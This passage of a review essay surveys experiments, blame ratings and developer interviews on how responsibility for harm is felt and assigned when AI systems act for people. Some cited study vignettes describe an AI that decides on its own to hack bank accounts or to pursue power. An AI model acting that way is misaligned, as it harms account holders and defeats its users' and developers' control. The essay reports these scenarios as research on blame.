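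This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make developers more careful by reminding them of the people downstream. The engineer already knows her assistant will write to strangers. The experiment suggests she would be more careful if she might be one of them, for instance if the assistant sometimes wrote to her own suppliers without her knowing which messages came from it. Using the assistant for her own email wouldn't have the same effect, because that would put her in the furniture shop's position, not the upholsterer's.

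### Deciding early and deciding together

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers varied different things. De Melo and colleagues compared early decisions with decisions in the moment, and each participant alone decided what their own car or agent would do. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not. In both of Klockmann and colleagues' studies, every dictator knew that their choices would train an algorithm, so these studies can't show whether training itself makes people more or less considerate. The pivotality study varied how many people shared the training.

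Deciding in advance may therefore make people more careful, while sharing the decision may make them less careful. Most developers, including the engineer, do both. Nobody has measured the two effects in the same experiment, so we don't know which is larger.

How precisely a person controls the machine probably matters too. De Melo and colleagues found that people became fairer when they specified exactly what their agents would do. In Köbis and colleagues' work, participants who only picked a dataset often cheated. Deciding in advance may encourage care mainly when people have to specify the act itself, and the engineer specifies very little of what her assistant does.

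Deciding in advance may also strengthen whichever norm people have in mind. That norm was an equal split in de Melo and colleagues' games, but people in Grosz and colleagues' negotiation may have thought that a good representative drives a hard bargain. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that after dealing with an artificial agent, people could change, often dramatically, which negotiating tactics they endorsed. If an engineer's colleagues judge a default by how few prompts it produces, more time to think could make her better at removing prompts.

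Researchers could test this reading by combining the two comparisons in one experiment. Participants would divide money with a stranger, either in the moment or by setting a policy that a program applies later, and either alone or with a partner. The researchers would have to keep each person's influence constant, for example by applying the choice of someone deciding alone to one stranger, and applying one partner's choice, picked at random, to two strangers. Each participant's choice would then affect one stranger on average, so people who cared only about the result would have no reason to be more selfish with a partner.

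Such an experiment would need more people than Klockmann and colleagues had. If participants' choices vary as much as those of the dictators in that study, about 80 deciders in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a seven-percentage-point effect of deciding early or of sharing. That is half the size of the gap Klockmann and colleagues found. The researchers should also ask some participants how responsible they feel before they learn the outcome, but not ask others, because the question itself might make people more careful.

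A fifth group could test a remedy that Klockmann and colleagues recommend, which is to give people who train algorithms explicit and salient individual responsibility. The researchers could tell one of two partners that they are the policy's named owner, without giving them more influence over it. If named owners were fairer than other partners, it would suggest that sharing had made people feel less responsible, and that a firm could partly reverse this by putting one engineer's name on each default. Named owners might also be fairer because they expected more blame, so the strangers should never learn the name.

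## Ratings of responsibility and blame when a machine is involved

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inferred how responsible people felt from what they did. Other researchers asked people to rate their own responsibility after working with a machine, or asked outsiders to rate everyone involved in an accident or a crime. The results look contradictory. People felt less responsible when working with a machine in one study but seemed to take on more responsibility in another, and outsiders sometimes blamed the machine and sometimes the nearest human.

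### When a machine narrows the choice

In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, people felt less responsible only when the software left them a single action. Those people also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less of what was going on. Because the researchers made every action in the last emergency end in a crash, people with two, four or six actions felt responsible for something they could not have prevented. Having a choice seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible.

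The lost responsibility did not shift to the developer, but some may have shifted to the machine. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI, but its results show a difference in those ratings between people with one action and people with six.

In the first nine emergencies the software never removed the safe action, so people left with only that option made better decisions than everyone else. Cutting the options from six to four or two brought no detectable improvement. The software improved decisions only when it left people one option, which also made them feel less responsible.

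The engineer with the office assistant can change limits, defaults and approval steps, so this evidence suggests she will keep feeling responsible as long as she sees these as choices. She might stop seeing them that way if a coding tool filled in standard permissions and left her only a button to accept them. The clerk at the furniture shop, who has only the controls the engineer leaves in, is closer to the overseers in the experiment.

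### Sharing a decision with a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel found that people felt about as responsible when they decided with a machine as when they decided with another person. They also had some people decide alone. Comparing deciding alone with deciding with a machine matters more here, because it shows whether a machine makes people feel less responsible at all.

A lone dictator could split the money evenly, 5 points each, or take 6 points and leave the recipient 1. When there were two dictators, the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. In the machine version, a computer chose for one of the two dictators, who still received the money. Participants knew that the computer chose the unfair split as often as people in an earlier session had. About 60 dictators made decisions in each version and rated their responsibility from 0 to 100 before they learned the outcome.

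Dictators who shared the decision with another person felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those with a human partner, a difference that chance could easily produce. Sharing the decision with a computer therefore reduced felt responsibility by roughly 16 points compared with deciding alone, about as much as sharing it with a person did.

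The lower ratings may have been accurate, because a lone dictator's selfish choice settled the outcome, while a selfish outcome with a partner required both to choose it. But either partner could still guarantee the recipient a fair split by choosing it. Lone dictators reported only 5 points more guilt than those with a human partner, a difference that was not significant given an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. Selfish choices were somewhat more common with a partner, but that difference was not significant either.

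One rating did depend on whether the partner was a machine. Dictators felt about 19 points more responsible for the other dictator's earnings when a computer had chosen on that person's behalf, but there was no such increase for the recipient. They may have felt that someone had to look after the other dictator, who no longer had a say. An engineer might likewise feel more responsible for the shop that lets her assistant act for it, but no more responsible for the upholsterer.

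The study's results warrant some caution because Kirchkamp and Strobel reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility in a 2017 conference abstract but none in the abstract they published in 2019. The earlier abstract may have referred to a different comparison, such as the one about the other dictator's earnings.

### Taking a larger share

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake processing loan applications. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. The story didn't indicate which of them had made the mistake. Participants used sliders to divide the responsibility between the two. The table shows the share out of 100 that they gave to the human in the second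 column.

| Mistake | Human | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that customers could not repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (later study) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discriminatory lending (later study) | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

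Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister these studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. This left more room to choose analyses that could make the results look stronger. The result in the first row is also weak by itself (p = 0.036). But the difference is in the same direction in every row, and it appeared again when the team had falsified customers' finances, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

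The slider is a bigger problem, because it measures a participant's share of the responsibility rather than how much they feel. Suppose someone would feel 76 points of responsibility alone and 60 with any partner, roughly the drop that Kirchkamp and Strobel found. If they also rate a human partner's responsibility at 60, they will set the slider at 50. If they rate an AI's at 48, because they doubt that software can be responsible for much, they will set it at 56 (60 out of 108). The slider then shows them taking on more responsibility with the AI, although they feel equally responsible with either partner and less responsible than they would alone. Nyilasy and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Kirchkamp and Strobel's. None of Nyilasy and colleagues' participants imagined working alone, so the results can't show whether the AI raised or lowered anyone's feeling of responsibility.

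Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how free people think each teammate is to make its own decisions. On their account, people see the AI as working within limits set by others, and hold the human more responsible, as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that the AI added to the human's share. Participants rated autonomy right after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, so some may just have been keeping their answers consistent. Neither how much of a mind people saw in the AI nor a sense that AI threatened their worth at work explained the shift.

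In the last study, people rated themselves about 9 points lower than they rated Jo for the same mistake, whichever teammate they had. Developers who judge themselves as leniently will probably expect less blame than they receive.

### How much in control people feel

Some researchers measure the sense of agency instead of asking about responsibility. They use the same kind of time estimates as Caspar and colleagues, in which longer estimates suggest a weaker feeling of control, and call the effect intentional binding.

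Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how automation affects people's sense of control, using a flight simulator and 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. The autopilot took over these steps one by one, until at the highest setting the participant only watched. A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. The more the autopilot did, the longer their estimates were and the lower they rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

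Those lower ratings were correct, since participants had done less. The experiment shows that people notice when a machine takes over, but it doesn't show that they disown what they still do. Berberian and colleagues also report that the time estimates and the ratings correlated strongly within each person (−0.84 on average), and take this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each person's correlation was based on only four settings, and any two measures that change steadily from one setting to the next will correlate strongly. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that the feeling of control also depends on how dependable the assistance is.

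Researchers interpret binding differently. Berberian and colleagues treat it as an indicator of the feeling of being in control. A review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, concludes from the same data that automation weakens people's perception that an action caused its effect. Under this second interpretation, someone could have that weaker perception and still feel fully responsible for the effect.

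Caspar and colleagues expected people to have a stronger sense of agency when their orders went to a robot than when they went to a person, because responsibility is harder to share with a robot. Their 2022 experiment used binding to measure agency and found no difference between the two cases, or between giving orders and relaying them. But how responsible people felt did depend on their role. If felt responsibility can change while binding stays the same, measuring binding is a poor substitute for asking people how responsible they feel.

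Time estimates would be of little use for studying developers in any case, because the harm from the engineer's default takes months to occur. Caspar and colleagues note that changes in the sense of agency no longer affect these estimates once an effect comes more than about four seconds after the action.

### After a machine fails

Outsiders' reactions to a machine's failure are just as mixed. Feier and colleagues' evidence that people treat decision-makers more leniently for delegating to a machine is weaker than it first appears. Their puzzle experiment had only 149 participants, and decision-makers could use their own answers instead of delegating. The algorithm made errors as often as the participants did, so it was no better than a human delegate. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units (€4). On average, people gave a small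 reward even after a bad result, as the table shows.

| Version | Own work failed | Delegate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human delegate | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Machine delegate | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The gain from delegating to the machine, about €0.44, was statistically significant (p = 0.041), while the gain from delegating to a human was not. Feier and colleagues did not test whether the two gains differed from each other. The p-values they report imply that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive at best.

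Delegating to a person did surprisingly little to protect delegators in Feier and colleagues' study, given that dictators in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment escaped most of their punishment that way. But the delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment had chosen to be selfish, while those in Feier and colleagues' study had only got a puzzle wrong. People may shift blame to a delegate only if the delegate meant harm.

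Participants did not take much advantage of the machine. Of those who could delegate to it, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a human, and the difference was not significant. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly at the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate. They also lost no credit for good outcomes by delegating to the machine. If people came to realise this, they would find it attractive to delegate risky decisions to a machine.

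Other researchers have found weaker reactions to machines. Feier and colleagues describe work by Bigman and colleagues in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by age, race or gender than when a human did. Feier and colleagues also cite evidence that people find less fault with a human who monitors an AI than with one who works without it. If everyone involved is blamed less, including the developer, then outsiders are assigning less blame overall rather than shifting it from one party to another.

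People often blame the machine when a self-driving car is involved. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Gill (2020) as an example. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two other studies in which people blamed the driving systems more than the humans. But in an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a robot that decided to use a polluting fertiliser got less blame than a human or a company that made the same decision.

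Elish has warned of the reverse problem, the "moral crumple zone," in which a person absorbs the blame for an accident largely outside their control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. In the engineer's case that person would most likely be the clerk, who typed the instruction and was the last human involved. If outsiders blame only the clerk, the engineer is better protected than if they had blamed the machine and asked who built it.

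### Blame for the developer

Few of these studies include questions about the developer. Carro and Lagnado included them in the fourth of five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about a widely used AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. In one version, the user told the AI to infiltrate the accounts, and the developer had released it despite tests showing that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the user asked it only to "generate money quickly" and went shopping, the AI decided on its own to hack the accounts, and the developer had not tested it properly. About 80 people read each version. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

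| Version | Party | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack; developer ignored its tests | Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| | User | 86 | 88 | 71 |
| | AI | 54 | 49 | 53 |
| User asked for money; developer tested too little | Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 |
| | User | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| | AI | 73 | 68 | 61 |

The developer got heavy blame in both versions, and significantly more than the AI even when the idea for the crime came from the AI. So a machine that picks its own methods does not necessarily shield its developers from blame, even though they are far from the harm.

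People thought the developer who had skipped the tests was less able to foresee the hack than the one who had ignored them (62 compared with 81), but they blamed both about equally. This suggests that an engineer who avoids sampling her assistant's outgoing mail so that she can plead ignorance would not be blamed any less for it. The user's request also differed between the two cases, though, so the comparison isn't clean. A user who orders a crime may take some of the blame that the better-informed developer would otherwise have got.

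Participants also estimated how likely the hack would have been without each party. Their estimates for the user were almost the same in both versions (59 and 57), but the user's blame was 88 in one and 36 in the other. Blame therefore depended on the user's intent and hardly at all on how likely the hack was without the user. A developer who argues that someone else would have released the same product may not persuade many people.

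The developers in Carro and Lagnado's study were plainly at fault, and one knowingly put speed to market ahead of safety. Neither version had a careful developer, so the study can't show how much people blame someone just for building the system. The office engineer is somewhere in between. She tested her assistant, listened to the testers and chose a default that many competent people would have chosen.

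Mentioning the developer also lowered the user's blame. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame was 50 in an earlier experiment with no developer and 36 in this one, although this version added that he had left the AI unattended. The AI's blame did not change significantly. People seem to shift blame between humans more readily than between a human and a machine, so any study that leaves out the developer probably overstates how much blame the user would get if the developer were mentioned.

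In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool, which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool got more blame than the model (79 compared with 70), and the user's blame fell to 28. The engineer's firm built the part of the assistant that acts and rents the part that plans. Nobody has tested whether people judge the makers as they judge the components, but if they do, she can't expect the AI company to take most of the blame.

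### Why the ratings disagree

A person's role explains a good deal about how responsible they are held. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants imagined working alongside the AI on a task that remained partly theirs, while Feier and colleagues' delegators had given the task away. It makes sense that people hold a teammate more responsible than a delegator, because the teammate was there when the mistake happened. Carro and Lagnado's developer was not there either, but had earlier neglected a developer's duty.

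How much control the person kept also matters, and outsiders can easily misjudge it. The overseers with one available action felt less responsible because they knew how little they could do. A newspaper reader who learns that "a human was monitoring the drone" doesn't know that five of the six buttons were greyed out. The overseer could therefore feel little responsibility and still get most of the blame, which is how a moral crumple zone would arise. The engineer, by contrast, controls a great deal that outsiders can't see, so they may blame her less than they would if they understood the settings.

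How people see the machine explains much of the remaining disagreement. In Carro and Lagnado's study, when the user spelled out the crime, participants treated the AI much like a tool and gave it 47 points of blame and the user 87. When the AI chose the crime, they gave it 74 and the user 50. The bank software in Nyilasy and colleagues' study was closer to a tool, and nobody knew whether it had made the mistake, so participants shifted responsibility towards the human.

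A machine still gets less blame than a human would in its place. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the vague instruction and a human decided to rob the bank. The human got 94 points of blame for the decision, compared with 74 for the AI in the original roles. The AI got 26 points for the instruction, compared with 50 for the human who had given it before.

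### If agents seem more autonomous

Agents that plan and act for longer without help will probably seem more autonomous. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that this will reduce blame for users more than for developers. Blame for the user fell sharply when the AI chose its own methods, while blame for a negligent developer stayed at about 80. Blame for the user and the AI was no different when the AI also chose its own goal, to gain power, than when it chose only its methods. That version had no developer, so we don't know whether people would blame the maker of such an AI more because they had built something dangerous, or less because they had lost control of it.

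Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that responsibility may shift away from developers if people come to see an AI as a moral agent comparable to a company. Their 975 American participants did not see current systems that way. A Tesla in self-driving mode, the highest-rated of 14 AIs, scored about as high as a chimpanzee for moral agency and below a corporation. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency. Better planning by an AI may therefore shift less blame away from its developers than Ladak and colleagues fear, at least while people still think of the AI as a game player or an office tool.

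Thinking of a machine as a tool may not reliably stop people from holding it responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that participants strongly perceived AI assistants as tools, yet thought that even basic ones shared responsibility with their users. More active assistants got more credit than blame.

How responsible developers feel probably depends on how they work with a coding agent. A developer who writes software with one is in much the same position as the bank employees in Nyilasy and colleagues' study. If people take a larger share of responsibility because the AI seems constrained, that share should shrink as the AI seems freer, and Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse for an AI with broad authority. The developer might then read the agent's code less carefully and feel that this was reasonable, since the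 agent had made the decisions.

An engineer who ships an assistant could feel less responsible for the same reason, while outsiders still blame her for not testing it. She would then take risks without expecting to be blamed, and the blame would come too late to make her more careful about that release. However, none of the people in these studies built AI systems for a living, and developers' own accounts may show that they feel more responsible than volunteers who have just read a paragraph about a bank.

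## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI

Developers who leave a risk alone tend to say either that the harm is not theirs to deal with or that their employer gives them no time or authority to deal with it. An engineer who thinks the harm is somebody else's problem might change her mind if she met someone the system had harmed, but one who already worries about it needs a manager who will let her address it. Interviewers can't easily tell the two explanations apart, because "it wasn't up to me" may be an excuse or an accurate description of the job.

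### Someone else's part of the system

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents to learn how modularity affects engineers' sense of responsibility. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into self-contained modules, so that someone can work on one without knowing the details of the others. AI engineers now typically combine other people's models and code, then pass the result to someone who will adapt it again.

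The participants agreed that AI can do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else in the chain. A researcher with a general method for tuning models wasn't worried about it beyond the usual ways of abusing machine learning. An engineer who had assembled translation demonstrations from existing components expected the next engineer to know about bias, and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to its users, but programme managers dealt with them for him, and he liked being able to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

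According to Widder and Nafus, participants often did not see ethical questions as within their "agency, capability, or responsibility". People without agency or capability are powerless, while people who think a question is not their responsibility feel less responsible. The interviews contain both. The translation engineer seems to have felt less responsible, since he could have checked the components he used but spoke as though he had no choice. Widder and Nafus had the impression that he believed this and was not making excuses. The technical lead was not powerless either. Colleagues sometimes brought him into conversations with customers, and he wanted this to stop. In this he resembles the dictators who did not click to find out whether they were hurting someone.

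Other participants sound more like they lacked power. One had no time for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked for it. Another learned from an announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the "object tracking" the client wanted would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client went away. She clearly felt some responsibility, though the team apparently lacked the power to refuse the project. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the project who had looked at the videos, which fits Bandura's point that people do harm more easily when they can't see the suffering.

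Participants passed responsibility only to other people, mostly clients, managers or fellow engineers. The interviews therefore show the problem of many hands but can't show what an autonomous machine adds to it.

Participants also believed they had more control over a product's effects as it came closer to a particular use, because it could be used in fewer ways. On that view, the engineer with the office assistant should feel more responsible than the AI company whose model she rents. But an assistant that can do anything in an inbox again has many possible uses, so she may again be able to excuse herself by saying that nobody could have foreseen how it would be used.

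### Eight ways of keeping harm at a distance

In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 people who developed machine-learning tools for prediction in American health care, recruited in 2019 and 2020 from software companies, insurers and hospitals. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so participants had less reason to give the answer that sounded best.

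Some participants accepted responsibility without prompting, while others played down the harm or their own part in it. Nichol and colleagues sorted these distancing remarks into eight types and called them moral disengagement, but did not claim that the psychological process Bandura describes had occurred. The table matches each type to the most similar mechanism on Bandura's list.

| Type of remark | An example, paraphrased | Closest mechanism |
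|---|---|---|
| No difference | Leaked financial data can do more damage than leaked health data | Advantageous comparison |
| Status quo is worse | A doctor's gut decision is scarier than a computer's | Advantageous comparison |
| Risks justified by benefits | Machine learning has so much to offer medicine | Moral justification |
| Not in my AI | Bias is more of a problem for other technologies | Disregard or distortion of consequences |
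| The software doesn't make decisions | The clinician decides whether to treat | Displacement of responsibility |
| Off-label use | It depends on the intentions of the users | Displacement of responsibility |
| Not my job | I am not a health economist | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Regulation prevents harms | Federal law already stops that from happening | Displacement of responsibility |

When these developers displaced responsibility, they moved it to clinicians, users and lawmakers. None of them blamed the machine, though Nichol and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers and students blamed their own mistakes on "computer error". A developer whose agent acts without asking anyone can't say that a clinician makes the final decision. The office engineer could say that customers make the final decision on payments above $500, which need their approval, even if she knows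 that they approve them without reading.

Calling such remarks moral disengagement assumes that they are excuses, but some may be true. Clinicians often do make the final decision, and current practice may well be worse than the software. If developers believe this on good evidence, they have no guilt to suppress.

In a later analysis, the same team found that 70% of the 40 participants made remarks that showed moral engagement. Most of these remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue, and fewer accepted responsibility for it, so the share who felt responsible was probably below 70%. Even if the participants had been randomly selected, the sample was so small that the share of such developers who would show moral engagement could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

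The 2022 paper reports that almost no participants made both engaged and disengaged remarks. If the later analysis used the same definitions, the disengaged group can't have been much larger than the 12 people who made no engaged remark. However, the paper quotes two participants as examples of both kinds of remark, so the groups were less separate than this suggests.

One of the engaged developers had built a program that decided insurance claims. Adjusting the threshold in such a program reduces either the claims wrongly paid or the claims wrongly refused, but increases the other. Managers did not understand the setting, so the developer chose it, and preferred to have claims paid. Others were more resigned, including one who said that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do". Few of the engaged developers described doing anything to prevent harm. In a related article, Nichol (2023)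 warns that self-regulation will struggle if developers regard the causes of harm as an inescapable part of health care and business.

### What developers imagine when a machine surprises them

Machine-learning systems regularly do things their makers did not expect. In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues found that developers' sense of responsibility was related to where these surprises occurred. They interviewed 64 people creating AI and five executives in 2018 and 2019. The participants' projects included a health-care robot, a fraud detector and self-driving cars.

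Most surprises came during technical work and were pleasant. One developer's network, trained to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, also sorted the drugs into groups without being trained to. Such surprises made AI seem magical and not fully understandable. Developers who had them pictured a bright future in which any harm was a long way off. They left moral questions to policymakers, ethicists or managers, or relied on general safeguards such as an off switch. One medical AI researcher said of where the work might lead, "we actually do not care too much".

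Less often, the surprise came from outside the technical work. A developer testing a health-care robot saw fear in the users' eyes. Another discovered that his image classifier was miscounting pedestrians and cyclists, and thought of a child on a scooter or a person in a wheelchair it might miss. Developers surprised in this way tried to find out how their systems worked and came to see them as machines they could control. They imagined specific harms and felt it was their job to prevent them. A developer of navigation software said, "It wasn't a sensation of guilt. It was more a feeling of responsibility". If he is typical, the guilt ratings in many of the experiments don't measure everything developers feel.

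About half of the participants mainly imagined a bright future, and about 30% mainly imagined a dark one. Those with more than ten years' experience were more likely to imagine both.

Of all the interviews with developers, these come closest to supporting the claim that the machine itself makes developers feel less responsible. Developers who found their systems mysterious left the consequences to others, while those who thought they could control their systems did not. Matthias ties responsibility to control, so he would predict roughly this result.

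However, causation may run in the opposite direction, since people who already feel responsible may seek out users, take their reactions seriously and remember them years later. Hagtvedt and colleagues also derived their account from the same interviews that support it, so it still needs testing on other developers.

None of the organisations had established practices for dealing with the consequences of AI, so developers had to work out moral questions for themselves, but many did not think these questions were theirs to answer. One who was automating office processes said that AI ethics was "really not my field". Some developers may have lacked the authority to delay a product, but powerlessness doesn't explain these interviews well.

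If Hagtvedt and colleagues are right, what an engineer hears about her product matters a lot. The office engineer heard testers complain about prompts and will probably see her assistant do clever things nobody asked for, but she won't see the upholsterer lose two contracts. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes a design exercise in which developers imagined being the people their tools would affect, and suggests that this encouraged them to think about consequences for others. This fits Klockmann and colleagues' finding that dictators became fairer when they might end up with the receiver's earnings.

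### Aware of the risk but not in charge

More recent interviews more strongly support the idea that developers feel responsible but powerless. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on in-depth interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily named risks, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. They blamed deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said that raising concerns "costs you professionally". She concluded that training individual engineers further would make no difference unless their working conditions changed.

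The engineers' wish for specific safeguards supports this reading, since people who felt no responsibility would have little reason to think about what they would have built. But people also say "my employer wouldn't let me" when they displace responsibility upward, as Bandura's soldiers did. Engineers can sincerely but wrongly believe that they would have acted if they had had more authority. A better test would be whether developers do more about risks once their employers let them.

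*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in the AI industry published up to August 2025. Before about 2022, developers who tested their models for unfair treatment of different groups mostly did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe established procedures, and in one, such testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employers supported it. We would expect this change either if developers had cared all along but lacked support, or if people generally do what they are paid to do.

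The review does show that the Manchester engineers' complaint is common. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work, such as checks on fairness, privacy and safety, a lower priority than other development. In many studies, people described frustration at the lack of time and staff, which suggests they felt they ought to be doing more. Some had colleagues who avoided such work because of these shortages.

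However, these figures are counts of studies, not of developers. Many of the studies used interviews with specialists in responsible AI, who are probably more concerned than the average engineer and have more to complain about.

More than 120 of the studies also found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the knowledge or training for it. Some applied every available measure of fairness without understanding what the measures meant. This problem is different from a lack of authority. Even if the engineer's manager gave her a month to test the assistant and the right to stop the release, she might not think to test what it tells strangers about a supplier.

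The two readings may also describe the same people at different times. Engineers whose proposed safeguards are repeatedly rejected may stop thinking of the risks as theirs, much as the drone overseers felt less responsible when they had only one action left. *Excuses, excuses* similarly argues that the AI market treats developers as central to the business but marginal as moral agents, which allows them not to think about their own responsibilities. If engineers do change in this way, the same engineer would sound frustrated in an early interview and say a few years later that the risks are not her job. Nobody has followed developers closely enough to see whether this change occurs.

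Deng and colleagues describe a study in which Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Vaast found that they perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is mildly encouraging, but people can think a topic has become more important without feeling more responsible for it.

### Asking developers how responsible they feel

Few researchers have used surveys to ask developers directly how responsible they feel. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people how responsible they felt for the ethical implications of the AI or other software they developed, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). A substantial portion gave high ratings. Most also said that their own values matched their organisation's, and they were generally positive about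 how it made decisions on responsible AI. From these answers, their employers didn't seem to be preventing them from acting. But in seven interviews for the same study, and in longer written accounts, people described their values giving way to economic pressure.

Respondents reported their overall feeling of responsibility for their software, so their answers can't show whether an automated intermediary reduces that feeling. Most of the 51 respondents were also not AI specialists. About half worked only in software development, and three gave their job as AI software developer or engineer.

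The wording of the questions matters because developers can take "responsible" to mean responsible for finishing the job. In the interviews for *This is Just a Prototype*, a 2020 study by Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They also had some ethical concerns, but they thought these were irrelevant during development, and the concerns did not affect their work. In Bandura's terms, they felt duty more than accountability. Rani and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking specifically about ethical implications.

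*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a much larger survey, with 414 participants from 43 countries. The questions were mainly about their familiarity with ethical principles and what they did about them, so the survey provides little evidence about how responsible they felt. A person's role was a major predictor of whether they considered these principles in practice. AI managers and requirements analysts, who work out what a system has to do, were more active than others in building ethical guidelines into development.

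This fits the powerless reading, since managers have more authority, but they may also be more active because writing guidelines is part of their job. Baldwin and colleagues also describe earlier research by Pant and colleagues, who found that accountability often shifted to users or upper management when the boundaries between roles were unclear. The office engineer could pass responsibility to the clerk or to her product manager.

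### Students looking for work

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) approached the question indirectly in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveying 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay highest among six considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Some had applied to companies involved in practices they said they objected to, such as military work or invading people's privacy. When the researchers pointed out this conflict, only 55% of those who had some concern and had applied to such a company said they were now less likely to apply for its jobs.

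When respondents explained how concerned they were about such practices, 18% gave reasons that the researchers classed as moral disengagement, the most common category. Many of them played down the harm, especially to privacy. Elsewhere in the survey, some respondents put the responsibility on managers, legislators or users, and respondents commonly argued that somebody else would take the job anyway. That argument is convenient, but it may also be correct, as in Falk, Neuber and Szech's experiment with mice.

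Other respondents felt they had no choice. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Interviews with established engineers probably understate this economic pressure, because a student without a job is less able to refuse work than an engineer with savings and a good reputation.

The 18% comes from students who were choosing an employer, most of whom had not yet released anything that could hurt anyone, so it is not an estimate of how many AI developers deny responsibility for harm their systems do. Classing a reason as disengagement is also a judgement, as it was for the developers Nichol and colleagues studied, because a student who sees little harm in data collection may simply disagree with the researchers.

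Respondents also thought other people in their field cared less than they did. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but respondents expected only 1% of the field to be that concerned. Part of this gap may be real, because people who care about such questions are more likely to finish a survey about them. But if engineers underestimate their colleagues' concern, each may keep quiet about a risky default because nobody else seems worried. If one of them mentioned it, the others would find out that they were not the only ones concerned.

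### Who answers such questions

Almost everyone in these studies volunteered. Nichol and colleagues contacted 76 developers, and 40 agreed to an interview. Hagtvedt and colleagues found that AI creators were wary of outsiders who might bring bad publicity, and the researchers relied partly on participants to recommend others. Developers who never think about harm are less likely to agree to talk about it for an hour, so the interviews probably make the profession look more concerned than it is.

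People also like to appear responsible. Rani and colleagues got high ratings when they asked about responsibility directly, but people put ethics last when Abdalla and colleagues made them choose between it and pay. The two groups were very different, and a person can feel responsible for harm and still need the money, but the contrast is a reason not to take the high ratings at face value.

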